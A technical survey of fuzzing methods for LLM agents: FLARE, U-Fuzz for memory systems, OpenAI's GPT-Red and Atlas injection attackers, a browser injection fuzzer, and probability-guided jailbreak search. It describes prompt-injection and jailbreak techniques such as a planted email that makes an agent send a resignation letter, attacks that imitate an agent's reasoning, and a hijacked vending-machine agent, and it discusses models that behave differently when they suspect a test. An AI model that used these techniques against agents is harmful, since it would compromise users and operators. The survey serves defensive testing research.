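Frelatage's figures exclude one application it could not run on. The paper's abstract reports 91.1% within-agent coverage for FLARE, slightly below the figure in the results table.

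An agent did its own task wrongly in 25 of the 56 failures that were not crashes. In one, an agent told to analyse property listings in Rome analysed Milan instead. Another 16 involved tools, such as a call with invalid arguments or a necessary call that the agent never made. In 11 cases the system stopped too early or didn't stop when it should have, and in 4 an agent spoke when it wasn't its turn.

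### When every fuzzer gets full marks

With anomalies excluded, FLARE and LLM-Fuzzer both covered every listed behaviour in all 16 applications. LLM-Fuzzer did so without access to the lists. Hui and colleagues suggest that today's multi-agent applications are simple enough for ordinary runs to exercise most of what each agent does.

This is a problem for the search as well as the comparison. Once the expected behaviours and legal orders have all appeared, coverage can rise only when an anomaly occurs. Every other run lowers the weight of its seed and mutator. If that goes on long enough, all the weights reach the lower limit and FLARE chooses seeds and mutators at random. The remaining anomalies offer little guidance because they are themselves failures, and coverage does not rise when a run only comes close to one. VeriGrey had the opposite problem, since almost any run could produce a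 new tool sequence.

Between-agent coverage distinguishes the fuzzers better, but only on a few applications. FLARE covered every legal order in 15 of the 16 applications, and LLM-Fuzzer did so in 13. The 12.5-point gap between them comes from two applications, Chess Simulation and Image Explainer.

Chess Simulation best shows why behaviour is worth measuring. All four fuzzers executed every statement and branch of its code, so branch coverage would have rated them equal, but only FLARE got the agents to take turns in a legal order. However, Hui and colleagues attribute FLARE's success to its task inputs and initial speaking orders, which come from its seeds and mutators. A fuzzer with the same seeds and mutators but no feedback might have done as well.

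ShortsMaker has only one legal order, and all four fuzzers covered it, so between-agent coverage was complete even though the application could not end its own workflow.

A longer list would help with saturation. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) extracted its list mechanically from the code, and its tests reached only 54 of 75 permitted tool uses and 36 of 48 handovers between agents. But higher coverage does not necessarily mean more failures found. In the agent memory tests in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026), a coverage-guided fuzzer reached more memories without a matching increase in failures found.

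### Better guidance or a better oracle?

FLARE found 61 failures and the other three fuzzers found 2 to 6 each, but those three could only detect crashes. If LLM-Fuzzer had also caused an agent to analyse Milan instead of Rome, the run would have finished normally and nobody would have counted the failure. Counting only crashes, LLM-Fuzzer found six and FLARE found five.

Hui and colleagues could have made the comparison fairer by running FLARE's oracle on the other fuzzers' logs, which they already had because they used them to calculate coverage. That would have shown how many more failures FLARE triggers, rather than how many more it recognises. To isolate the effect of the guidance, they would also have had to run FLARE with its weights frozen, much as the AgentFuzz team tested their fuzzer with randomly chosen seeds. The paper contains no such ablation and doesn't state how many runs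 each fuzzer had.

One experiment in the paper suggests how much the oracle matters. Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro as FLARE's model and repeated the evaluation. Between-agent coverage fell from 96.9% to 90.6%, and within-agent coverage from 91.4% to 81.6%, but the number of failures other than crashes rose from 56 to 67. They attribute the rise to Gemini's better reasoning when it compares logs with specifications. Gemini also rewrote the lists, so the two sets of coverage figures aren't strictly comparable, and some of the 11 extra failures could be false alarms. Still, if finding failures depended mainly on coverage, the number found should not have risen by 20% while both coverage measures fell.

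### Errors in the lists and the logs

FLARE uses a model to identify which behaviours there are to cover and to check whether a run covered them, and the model's output can be wrong in both steps. AFL measures coverage directly, by recording which jumps the program made.

The list seems to vary from one fuzzer to the next. For Joke Maker, a role-playing application, the table gives within-agent coverage of 77.8% for FLARE, 75% for LLM-Fuzzer, 66.7% for Frelatage and 90% for PythonFuzz. These look like 7 out of 9, 6 out of 8, 4 out of 6 and 9 out of 10. A single list would need at least 180 entries to produce all four percentages, which seems unlikely for such a small program. Unless the figures are averages over repeated runs, the model probably wrote a new list for each fuzzer. In that case, FLARE's lead of 1.3 points over LLM-Fuzzer on this measure means very little.

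An incomplete list also inflates coverage, because the denominator is smaller when the model leaves out a behaviour that is hard to trigger.

Mistakes in reading the logs affect the search more directly. Coverage is cumulative, so when the model wrongly marks a behaviour as seen, the entry stays marked, and a later run that really produces the behaviour adds no coverage. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) shows how unreliable this reading can be, using a test in which models located errors in the traces of a multi-agent research system. When GPT-4.1 read a whole trace at once, only 10.7% of the locations it flagged matched those that people had marked. GPT-5.4 reached 29.2%, and 82.3% when it judged each step separately.

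Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, a company that sells evaluation software, and found inconsistencies in the human labels. Locating an error is also harder than matching a log to a list of expected behaviours, so FLARE's error rate may be much lower. But the result is still a reason to check the mapping by hand on a sample of logs, and to have the model read each log in small pieces.

To save space, the oracle receives only the beginning, middle and end of each agent's messages, together with the tool calls and the order of speaking, so it can miss a mistake elsewhere in a long message. Human reviewers found 61 of the 64 parts of the specifications correct, but Hui and colleagues report no similar check of the behaviour lists, the log mapping or the 56 failures. The second model's review is only a partial safeguard because it uses the same specification and logs as the first. If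 the specification misstates who may speak after whom, both models are likely to report a correct run as a failure.

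## U-Fuzz: testing memory with retrieval visible and hidden

U-Fuzz, a fuzzer released in September 2026, tests agents that keep memories from one conversation to the next. It looks for failures in which the stored memories are correct but the agent uses them wrongly. U-Fuzz can take its feedback directly from the retrieval record, the ranked list of memories that the memory system returns for each question. Ordinary code can compare two such lists, whereas FLARE relies on a language model to judge which behaviours a log contains.

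With that record visible, U-Fuzz found 1.5 to 2.3 times as many failures as a fuzzer guided only by coverage of the memories. A version that sees only the agent's final response beat two simpler fuzzers, but the experiment doesn't show how many failures it missed by working without the record.

### How correct memories lead to wrong answers

When a user asks something, the memory system picks the few entries that seem most relevant, and the scaffold adds only those to the prompt. In one example from *MemFail* (2026), a set of stress tests for memory systems, a woman writes to her old teacher only when she is in her hometown. When asked whether she would write from a distant resort, the system retrieved a vaguer memory about "certain visits to places", and the model answered "maybe" when the correct answer was no.

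U-Fuzz groups such failures by whether they are triggered by the question, such as when a harmless rewording retrieves different evidence, or by a change in the memory, such as when an outdated value ranks above its replacement. Systems can't simply overwrite old values, because users also ask about the past. In tests reported in *PACMI* (2026), a method that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of historical questions correctly.

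### Changing one thing at a time

Each U-Fuzz seed consists of a saved memory state and a question. The fuzzer has six ways to change one or the other. The examples come from the designers' case studies.

| Mutation | Example | Correct behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rephrase the question | "Melanie's pets' names" becomes "the names of Melanie's pets" | Same answer |
| Ask about something else in memory | The date of a museum visit becomes the date of a pottery workshop | The other date |
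| Ask about something not in memory | A question about two model kits now names one the user never started | Say that the information is missing |
| Update a memory | Weekly tennis becomes fortnightly tennis | The new frequency |
| Delete a memory | Remove what Caroline researched | Stop giving the old answer |
| Change an unrelated memory | Add a fact about Caroline, then ask which instruments Melanie plays | Same answer |

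Because only one thing changes, the tester can work out the correct behaviour from the original case and knows what caused any difference. If the question and the memory changed together, either change could cause a wrong answer. Changes can still accumulate over several rounds, because U-Fuzz uses the mutants it keeps as seeds.

U-Fuzz checks every mutant before running it. A language model may supply the wording, but it doesn't choose what to change or decide whether the change is valid. For a rephrased question, the fuzzer extracts the person, attribute and time period again and discards the mutant if any has changed. This guards against the problem Lyu and colleagues had when rewording changed the meaning of some programming tasks.

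### Three signals from the retrieval record

U-Fuzz first tries mutations that it hasn't yet applied to a seed. It then uses three signals to decide which mutants to keep and which of those to mutate first:

- Coverage is the share of the retrieved memories that no earlier run in the current round had retrieved.
- Novelty is 1 if the ordered list of top results is new in this round, and 0 otherwise.
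- Divergence applies only to rephrased questions. It measures how far the ranking has moved from the original question's ranking, although the meaning is the same.

To calculate divergence, U-Fuzz compares the two lists at every depth. If A₁ is the overlap between their top results, A₂ the share that their top two have in common, and so on down to the last position k, then

divergence = 1 − [0.1 × (A₁ + 0.9A₂ + … + 0.9ᵏ⁻¹Aₖ) + 0.9ᵏAₖ].

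The fuzzer keeps a mutant if its coverage is above zero or its novelty is 1. A mutant's priority is the plain average of the signals that apply to it.

Suppose an assistant has five memories and retrieves three for each question:

1. Lena works in the Oslo office (recorded in March).
2. Lena has moved to the Bergen office (recorded in June).
3. Lena takes the train to work.
4. Tom works in the Oslo office.
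5. Tom is allergic to nuts.

The seed question, "Which office does Lena work in?", retrieves memories 2, 1 and 3, and the agent correctly answers Bergen. U-Fuzz then runs four mutants in order.

| Mutated question | Retrieved | Coverage | Novelty | Divergence | Priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "What is Lena's office?" | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Discarded |
| "Where is Lena's office?" | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
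| "Lena works in which office?" | 1, 4, 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| "Which office does Tom work in?" | 4, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | Not used | 0.50 |

The third mutant rightly gets the highest priority, because the Bergen memory has dropped out and the agent will probably answer Oslo. The second mutant could produce the same wrong answer, since the outdated memory now comes first, but it ranks below the question about Tom, for which retrieval worked. Swapping the top two results affects only A₁, so it always gives a divergence of 0.10, however many memories the system returns. The formula therefore gives little weight to cases where an old value moves above its replacement.

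U-Fuzz keeps any mutant that retrieves a new list of memories. A list containing a memory that no earlier run had retrieved is always new, so coverage affects the order of mutants but not which ones U-Fuzz keeps. New lists are as easy to produce as VeriGrey's new tool sequences (100 memories allow 970,200 ordered lists of three), so most of the guidance has to come from the priorities.

### Why the search never sees the failure labels

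After each run, an oracle compares the agent's behaviour with what the mutation should have produced. U-Fuzz records this verdict only for the final count, not to keep or rank mutants. AgentVigil favours prompts that have already succeeded, but U-Fuzz is meant to find many different failures, and a search that rewarded failure could use up its test runs on rewordings of one mistake.

Keeping the labels out also stops faulty reference answers from misdirecting the search. LoCoMo, one of the two benchmarks used to test U-Fuzz, has such answers. *DolphinBench* (2026) cites an audit, Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), that found wrong reference answers for 99 of 1,540 questions, or 6.4%. The audit lists invented facts among the errors. *LazyMem* (2026) found 19 faulty answers and excluded them before deciding which part of a memory system had caused each remaining error.

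A faulty reference can still turn a correct response into a reported failure at the end. The audit's 99 errors outnumber the failures U-Fuzz found on any one memory system, so a developer should check each reported failure by hand. The separation may also cause U-Fuzz to miss failures, because a failure can point to a weak spot where similar questions would fail too, and U-Fuzz doesn't use that information. None of the versions tested used the labels, so it is unknown whether leaving them out helped or hurt.

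### Results with retrieval visible

The designers tested four memory systems: Mem0, A-Mem, Graphiti and one they call MemOS. They cite the MemoryOS paper for MemOS, but *EvalMem* (2026) treats the two as separate systems. Every fuzzer had the same seeds and budget, with 8,000 valid runs on LoCoMo and 4,000 on LongMemEval-S, another collection of long conversations with questions about them. Each cell gives the number of unique failures on LoCoMo, then on LongMemEval-S, averaged over three campaigns.

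| Fuzzer | Mem0 | A-Mem | Graphiti | MemOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random mutation | 12.7 / 9.3 | 21.7 / 16.0 | 18.7 / 17.3 | 15.0 / 12.7 |
| Language model writes and selects mutants | 22.0 / 26.0 | 29.7 / 32.0 | 27.3 / 23.7 | 26.0 / 25.7 |
| Language model predicts failures | 23.3 / 21.7 | 35.7 / 39.3 | 23.3 / 32.0 | 25.3 / 23.0 |
| Coverage only | 27.7 / 25.0 | 31.3 / 33.3 | 30.3 / 30.7 | 30.0 / 29.0 |
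| U-Fuzz, questions only | 33.0 / 31.3 | 57.0 / 48.0 | 39.7 / 36.7 | 41.3 / 35.7 |
| U-Fuzz, memories only | 27.0 / 28.7 | 48.3 / 45.3 | 51.3 / 42.7 | 27.3 / 26.0 |
| U-Fuzz, full | 45.3 / 40.3 | 73.3 / 66.3 | 62.0 / 53.0 | 53.7 / 42.7 |

The full version did best in all eight comparisons, but new failures were rare. On LoCoMo, it found one per 109 to 177 runs. Changing questions worked better than changing memories on every system except Graphiti, which stores facts in a graph that updates and deletions can reshape. The designers observed that changing questions finds failures quickly but then stops finding new ones, while changing memories starts slowly and keeps finding more. The budget counts only valid runs, so it excludes the extra work of building and checking new memory states.

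U-Fuzz and the coverage-only fuzzer retrieved shares of the memories that were within four percentage points of each other in every comparison, so U-Fuzz's lead didn't come from reaching more memories. Retrieving a memory once shows that the system can reach it, but a failure may appear only when the question is worded differently or a competing memory is added.

The evidence for coverage is more favourable in systems that look up passages in a document collection before answering. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, ordered test questions so that each retrieved as many unseen passages as possible, a method that needs no reference answers. On four financial datasets, with GPT-4o mini, this ordering scored 10% to 25% higher than random order on a standard measure of how early tests expose distinct faults. On a medical dataset,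 the change ranged from a 3% loss to a 22% gain, depending on the type of failure.

The definition of a distinct fault probably makes the method look better than it is. Kim and colleagues count two failures as one fault if the retrieved passages overlap by more than 80%, so a search that seeks unseen passages will tend to find "distinct" faults sooner, even if one defect in the retriever causes many of them.

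U-Fuzz's ablations on LoCoMo removed one signal at a time. Coverage widened the range of memories reached the most, while novelty and divergence helped the fuzzer find different behaviour among memories it had already reached. Because no version removed all three signals and kept the rest of U-Fuzz unchanged, the results don't separate the total value of feedback from the value of trying all six mutations systematically.

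### Results with retrieval hidden

When an agent doesn't expose which memories it retrieved, U-Fuzz groups the agent's final responses by similarity of meaning. It keeps a mutant if the resulting response is unlike every group seen so far in the round. This signal is cruder, since a correct answer about Tom may look new only because the question was about Tom, and "Lena works in Oslo" may be too similar to "Lena works in Bergen" to count as new.

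| | Retrieval visible | Retrieval hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory systems | Mem0, A-Mem, Graphiti, MemOS | Mem0, Graphiti |
| Benchmarks | LoCoMo, LongMemEval-S | LoCoMo |
| Valid runs | 8,000 and 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Fuzzers compared with U-Fuzz | Four | Random mutation and a language model that writes and selects mutants |

When retrieval was hidden, U-Fuzz found more failures than either alternative on both memory systems, with GPT-5.5 and with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its designers conclude that access to retrieval helps guide the search and locate failures, but that U-Fuzz can find failures without it.

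The experiment supports the last part of that conclusion. It can't show how much retrieval access improves the search, because the visible and hidden versions weren't run side by side, and the two settings have two systems and one benchmark in common but different budgets. A direct test would use the same models and memory systems for both versions and give each 2,000 runs.

The hidden setting also isn't fully black-box. U-Fuzz needs independent confirmation of a memory change before counting it as valid, such as a success message from the memory system or an entry in its log. Asking the agent whether it remembers the new fact can't provide that confirmation, because the test is examining the agent's memory. The designers also had the models write out their reasoning, which gave the fuzzer more text to compare than many products would show.

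### Locating the failure

Hiding retrieval is more certain to make failures harder to diagnose. If the assistant says that Lena works in Oslo, the developer can't tell why from the response alone. The Bergen memory may have been missing from the results, in which case the developer should fix retrieval. If both memories were there and the model used the old one, better retrieval may not help, and the developer could try adding dates to the entries.

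Both kinds of failure are common enough to matter. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) tested nine combinations of storage and retrieval on LoCoMo with GPT-5-mini. The model lacked the information it needed on 11% to 46% of questions, including cases where the system had lost a detail when it first stored the conversation. It misused relevant memories on 4% to 8% of questions.

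A retrieval record doesn't show whether a missing memory ranked too low or was never stored. *EvalMem* can tell the two apart, but only by inspecting the whole store as well as the text passed to the model and the final answer. Across seven memory systems using GPT-4o mini, it traced errors to retrieval on 22.1% of LoCoMo questions, to storage on 7.7% and to answering on 6.5%. Even with full access, the search of the store has to be thorough. A simple search missed 29.8% of the evidence known to be there, compared with 4.4% for an improved one. Those misses would have made retrieval failures look like storage failures.

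Testers who can edit the retrieved text can also test the model separately from retrieval. In *When Knowledge Changes*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) altered passages after retrieval, just before the model read them. If the model then responds wrongly, the fault is in the model, because retrieval has not changed. They also altered the source documents and ran retrieval again. The two methods exposed largely different faults, with an overlap of 12% to 45%, so it is worth using both where possible.

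Retrieving an updated fact often isn't enough for an agent to use it. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, gave agents tasks such as issuing a refund after the agreed amount had changed. With GPT-4.1 mini, the retrieved memories included the latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Old and new values often arrived together, with no sign of which was current. In a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 5, agents completed 75% of such tasks with this kind of retrieval and all of them with memories that kept only the latest value.

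The retrieval record can also show that memory worked even though the task failed. Mishra and Mishra gave Claude Opus 4.8 the full history of earlier conversations, and it completed only 75% of the refund tasks. In the transcripts, the model quoted the remembered amounts but asked for a supervisor's approval, because only the user's statements supported them. An automatic check counted these runs as failures, although a cautious company might want that behaviour.

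## OpenAI's Atlas testing: reasoning traces as feedback

A retrieval record shows which memories reached a model but not how the model interpreted them. The model's reasoning text sometimes shows this. OpenAI used such text to test ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an automated attacker that reads the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt and revises its injection.

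OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outsiders, and it expects the extra information to keep its testers ahead of real attackers. That is plausible, but OpenAI has published no experiment that measures the benefit. The closest evidence, from an attacker called GPT-Red that OpenAI announced in July 2026, doesn't separate the benefit of reading the reasoning from the benefit of seeing what the agent did.

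### Trying an injection before submitting it

Atlas's agent could read pages, click and type in the user's own browser, including on sites where the user was logged in. OpenAI shut Atlas down in August 2026 and later brought its computer-use features to a ChatGPT extension for Chrome, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports. The test method would still suit any agent whose developer can run it in simulation.

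The attacker is a language model, and one attempt goes like this:

1. While reasoning about its goal, the attacker proposes an injection.
2. A separate simulator runs the Atlas agent as if it had come across that text during its work.
3. The simulator returns the full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker revises the injection and runs the simulation again, several times if necessary, before it commits to a final version.

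OpenAI trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The company chose this method because the attacks it wanted could take tens or hundreds of steps, and it is hard to tell from the final success or failure which steps went wrong.

In OpenAI's one worked example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this task, the agent reads the planted email, treats it as an instruction, and sends the user's boss a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

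OpenAI reports that the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. But it did not publish success rates before or after the update, the number of simulations per attack, or a comparison with an attacker that saw only the agent's actions. The post therefore shows that the method found at least one serious attack, but provides very little evidence about why it succeeded.

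The search in this account is gray-box, although OpenAI describes its access to its own models as white-box. The feedback is a written record of reasoning and actions and includes no weights or activations.

### A fuzzer whose mutator learns

Much like a fuzzer, the attacker proposes an input, runs the target, observes the result and revises the input. The main difference is that training also stores what worked in the attacker's weights, so it starts the next campaign more skilled. VeriGrey stores its discoveries only as seeds, and the model that writes its mutations does not improve during a campaign. The trained attacker has no seed queue or energy rule, because the model decides whether to edit its last attempt or start again.

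*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attacker in more detail. The team started from GPT-5.5 and trained it against a varied group of other models, which OpenAI trained at the same time to resist its attacks. An attacker trained against a single model tended to settle on a narrow set of techniques. GPT-Red writes its attack to a file, sends the file to the target through a tool, reads what comes back and edits the file. It sometimes sees the target's full trajectory and often gets token probabilities, and the tool can add comments from judge models.

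The training system does not use this feedback to score the attack. When GPT-Red submits its final version, the system discards all the trial runs, checks that the attack obeys the rules, inserts it and runs the target again. GPT-Red earns a reward only if the attack is valid and succeeds in this new run.

GPT-Red also does something close to ordinary fuzzing within a single attempt. In one published run, it wrote a script to try five wordings of an attack five times each. Four wordings worked every time and the fifth worked once. The script compared only the target's answers, because a success count is quicker to read than 25 passages of reasoning when choosing among near-identical wordings. Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, told MIT Technology Review that the model is "extremely persistent" in refining an attack once it has found one (*Meet GPT-Red*, 2026).

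### What reasoning adds to a log of actions

Reasoning text can show whether an agent rejected an injection or never noticed it, which VeriGrey's tool log cannot show. The reasoning can also show that an agent misunderstood where the injected text came from, which calls for a different revision. Wallace and colleagues print several examples of targets' reasoning.

| Model | User's or developer's task | What the reasoning shows | Result |
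| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | Find user interviews in company files | It recognises injected instructions and dismisses them | Attack fails |
| GPT-5.1 | Write a PDF agenda for a children's sports camp | It decides that planted payment details belong in the document | Attack succeeds |
| GPT-5.4 | Look up data on a cryptocurrency | It takes planted text for an instruction from the scaffold | Attack succeeds |
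| Not named | Sort a message into a category | It decides that only one labelled part of the message counts | Attack succeeds |

An attacker could learn something different from each row. If the agent recognised the injection, the wording was too conspicuous. If it accepted the text but took no action, the instructions may have been unclear. If it never mentioned the text, the text may have been in the wrong place, and more persuasive wording probably wouldn't help.

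The cryptocurrency case also shows why searching the reasoning for suspicious words isn't enough. Wallace and colleagues gave the same attack to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, and both models used the word "injection" in their reasoning. GPT-5.4 used it to mean something the scaffold had added and decided to obey it, while GPT-5.6 used it to mean untrusted text and decided to ignore it. A fuzzer that counted mentions would score the two runs equally. Distinguishing them requires a model that can interpret the word in context, and that model will make mistakes, as FLARE's log-reading models probably do.

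This extra detail should matter most on models that nearly always resist. After training against GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attacker writes to the model as a user or developer. Indirect injections succeed more often, but still rarely. Almost all of a fuzzer's attacks on such a model would fail, and most of the failed runs would show ordinary tool calls. The agent's reasons for resisting could still vary between prompts, which would give the fuzzer a way to rank them. It is an open question whether those differences predict success.

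### Raw reasoning and summaries

Hosted models' reasoning summaries may well preserve an outright refusal. In one VeriGrey test, Gemini CLI's visible reasoning showed that it had identified an injection as suspicious. Summaries are more likely to omit a brief misunderstanding, such as GPT-5.4's mistake about the scaffold, which took up one short, clumsy sentence. A summary such as "preparing the answer from the token data" would describe that turn accurately but leave out the mistake, so an attacker could learn nothing useful from it.

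Summaries can also hide the order of events. Suppose an agent plans to follow an injected instruction, then notes in its reasoning that the user never asked for it, and stops. The raw trace shows that the attack nearly succeeded and what stopped it. A summary such as "Considered an instruction in the email and decided not to follow it" keeps the outcome but omits the near miss.

This gap is the advantage OpenAI means when it says its attacker can use traces that outsiders never see. If finding a working attack takes OpenAI 10 attempts and an outsider 100, OpenAI has a good chance of finding and fixing the weakness first. The size of this advantage is unknown, though, and it is combined with others. OpenAI can also run as many simulations as its budget allows, without the risk of being detected and having its account blocked.

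GPT-Red's best-known discovery suggests that private traces aren't always necessary. The attack imitates the agent's reasoning, so that the agent treats the attacker's conclusions as ones it has already reached. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, puts the attack's success rate above 95% on GPT-5.1 and below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that researchers outside OpenAI discovered the same kind of attack independently. OpenAI's attackers are reasoning models, so they already write in roughly the right style. An outsider can learn that style from the raw reasoning of an open-weight model.

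Fixing the weaknesses found by an attacker that can see the agent's reasoning may also leave others in place, because people who can't see the reasoning may find different attacks. OpenAI continues to use human and third-party testers alongside GPT-Red, which reduces this risk to some extent.

### When the reasoning misleads

The main objection to this kind of feedback is that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

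If injections work like those hints, an agent's reasoning won't mention most of the injections that influence it, and an attacker will discard promising text because it appears to have had no effect. But the comparison is loose, because a model can change a one-letter answer without writing out any reasoning. To send a letter of resignation, an agent has to find the right address, write the letter and send it, and those steps are harder to plan without writing some of the plan down. Both models also date from early 2025, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026.

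A simulator creates a further difficulty because an agent that suspects a test might resist an injection that it would follow on a real website. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has a section on what OpenAI calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. If the agent's suspicion appears in the trace, the attacker can make the page more realistic, but otherwise the attacker will mistake the result for ordinary resistance and change the wrong thing.

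Defenders of reasoning feedback can reply that a search signal only has to be right more often than chance, since the oracle judges success separately. A calculation with invented numbers shows how far this goes. Suppose 10% of failed prompts are promising, so that a mutant of one succeeds 20% of the time, while mutants of the others succeed 1% of the time. If the fuzzer picks failed prompts at random, a mutant succeeds with probability

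0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 2.9%.

Now suppose the reasoning is a poor guide. It flags only 40% of the promising prompts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The share of flagged prompts that are promising is

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09) = 31%,

and a mutant of a flagged prompt succeeds with probability

0.31 × 0.2 + 0.69 × 0.01 = 6.9%.

The fuzzer needs about 15 runs per success instead of 34, even though the signal misses most of the promising prompts and most of what it flags is worthless.

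The reply is right about efficiency, provided that an agent that discusses an injection at length is close to following it. The agent may instead be explaining why it won't. If refusals like this are more common, a fuzzer that keeps the injections the agent discusses most will do worse than one that picks at random.

The reply also doesn't address failures that the search never reaches. In the example, the fuzzer skips the 60% of promising prompts whose influence doesn't show in the reasoning. A developer who fixes everything such a fuzzer finds could be left with an agent whose remaining weaknesses mostly don't show in its reasoning either. Running part of the search on actions alone would reduce that risk. The oracle also can't ensure that a diagnosis is correct. It can confirm that the agent sent the letter, but if the stated reason for sending it is wrong, a fix based on that reason may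 not work.

### The missing ablation

OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes only the reasoning. The closest is a test by Wallace and colleagues in which an internal model with no special training as an attacker tried to make a GPT-5-series model break a higher-priority instruction in a conversation. They compared independent attempts with the same number of sequential attempts, where the attacker could read the results so far. The attacker succeeded more often when working in sequence, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts.

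Feedback of some kind therefore helps. The lead could come from the target's trajectory, token probabilities or judges' comments, which the tool that returns the results can supply together. It could also come from the attacker seeing its earlier attempts and not repeating them.

A second comparison used scenarios from the large injection contest described earlier, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants without access to the target, and much better when it could try its attacks on the target first. GPT-Red did better still, finding a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans. GPT-5.5's improvement again shows the value of testing attacks on the target, and GPT-Red's lead over GPT-5.5 shows the added effect of training. Neither result isolates the contribution of the reasoning traces.

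In one of its most realistic tests, GPT-Red targeted an agent, built by Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulated copy, and OpenAI says it could observe the copy's tool calls. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. A log of actions was evidently enough for the attack, though access to the agent's reasoning might have shortened the search.

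The ChainFuzzer and CoER ablations don't settle the matter either, because both removed more than the reasoning.

A proper test would give one attacker the full trace, a second the same trace with a summary in place of the reasoning, and a third only the actions. All three would get the same number of simulator runs. Each would also need to be trained with the same kind of information it gets in the test, because an attacker trained to rely on reasoning might do badly just because the reasoning was removed. OpenAI has everything it needs to run this experiment, and anyone else could run a smaller version on an open-weight model.

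### Watching the browser from outside

Someone testing another company's browser agent usually can't read its raw reasoning, but can control the page the agent visits. Two months before OpenAI's post, Cohen (2025) built a fuzzer that relies on this control, described in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers*. The fuzzer opens a new tab with a page containing a hidden injection, has the agent process the page, and checks whether the agent clicks a planted link. This click oracle is hard to trigger by mistake, but it misses attacks that cause harm without a click, such as by putting false information into the agent's summary of a page.

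For feedback, the fuzzer records changes to the page, console messages and errors, network requests, the time before any click, and the text of the agent's reply. It passes the details of the last five attempts to a language model, which writes the next page. These details don't affect which of the 248 attack templates the fuzzer starts from. In 30% of rounds it picks a template at random and uses it unchanged. In the rest, it picks one with probability proportional to

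base weight × e^(2 × past success rate),

so a template that has worked 30% of the time is 1.8 times as likely to be chosen as an equally weighted one that has never worked.

Page events are a weaker guide than reasoning and can be misleading. The page may stay unchanged whether an agent rejects an injection or overlooks it. A page's own scripts can also change its contents or send requests, and the code Cohen presents labels every request it intercepts as the agent's. But monitoring page events is practical because it needs no cooperation from the agent's developer.

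There is no good evidence yet of how well it works. Cohen's abstract reports that AI browsers and extensions failed in 58% to 74% of cases by the tenth round, but the body of the paper calls those figures a projection. The test agent was an in-house simulation. The paper also describes the success rates in its comparison of attack-writing models (5%, 8% and 15%) as illustrative.

Cohen's most useful observation is that the agent's replies sometimes contained a clue to why an attack had failed, such as a statement that the agent couldn't find the element it was supposed to click. That suggests the agent had understood the instruction and the problem was in the page, so the fuzzer should keep the wording and move the link. An attacker who could read the agent's full reasoning could expect such clues more often than an outsider, who sees them only when the agent mentions the problem to the user.

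## Gemini testing and NeuronFuzz: numbers from inside the model

A model computes numbers, such as activations and token probabilities, before it writes an agent's replies, tool calls and reasoning text. A tester who can read those numbers may be able to tell two failed prompts apart even when the agent gave both the same refusal. Token probabilities require the least access, since a provider can return them with a response. Reading activations usually requires running the model on one's own machines.

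The evidence for these signals is mixed. In Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini, published in May 2025, attacks guided by token probabilities did worse overall than one guided by the model's written output. NeuronFuzz, released in August 2026, used activations to find jailbreaks for 76% to 100% of harmful requests on five open-weight models. But in the only ablation of its search, most of the gain came from gradients, which require full access to the model.

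### A rising probability behind a refusal

Suppose an injection tells an email assistant to forward a message to a stranger, and the assistant refuses. Just before refusing, the model assigned nearly all of the probability to tokens that begin a refusal and 0.1% to the token that opens a tool call. The fuzzer mutates the injection repeatedly and reads the tool-call token's new probability each time. For simplicity, assume that once the model opens a tool call, it always completes the unwanted one.

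| Prompt | Probability of the call | Likeliest reply | Chance of a call in ten runs | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting prompt | 0.1% | Refusal | 1% | Seed |
| First mutant | 0.05% | Refusal | 0.5% | Discarded |
| Second mutant | 0.3% | Refusal | 3% | Kept |
| Third mutant | 0.8% | Refusal | 8% | Kept |
| Fourth mutant | 2% | Refusal | 18% | Kept |

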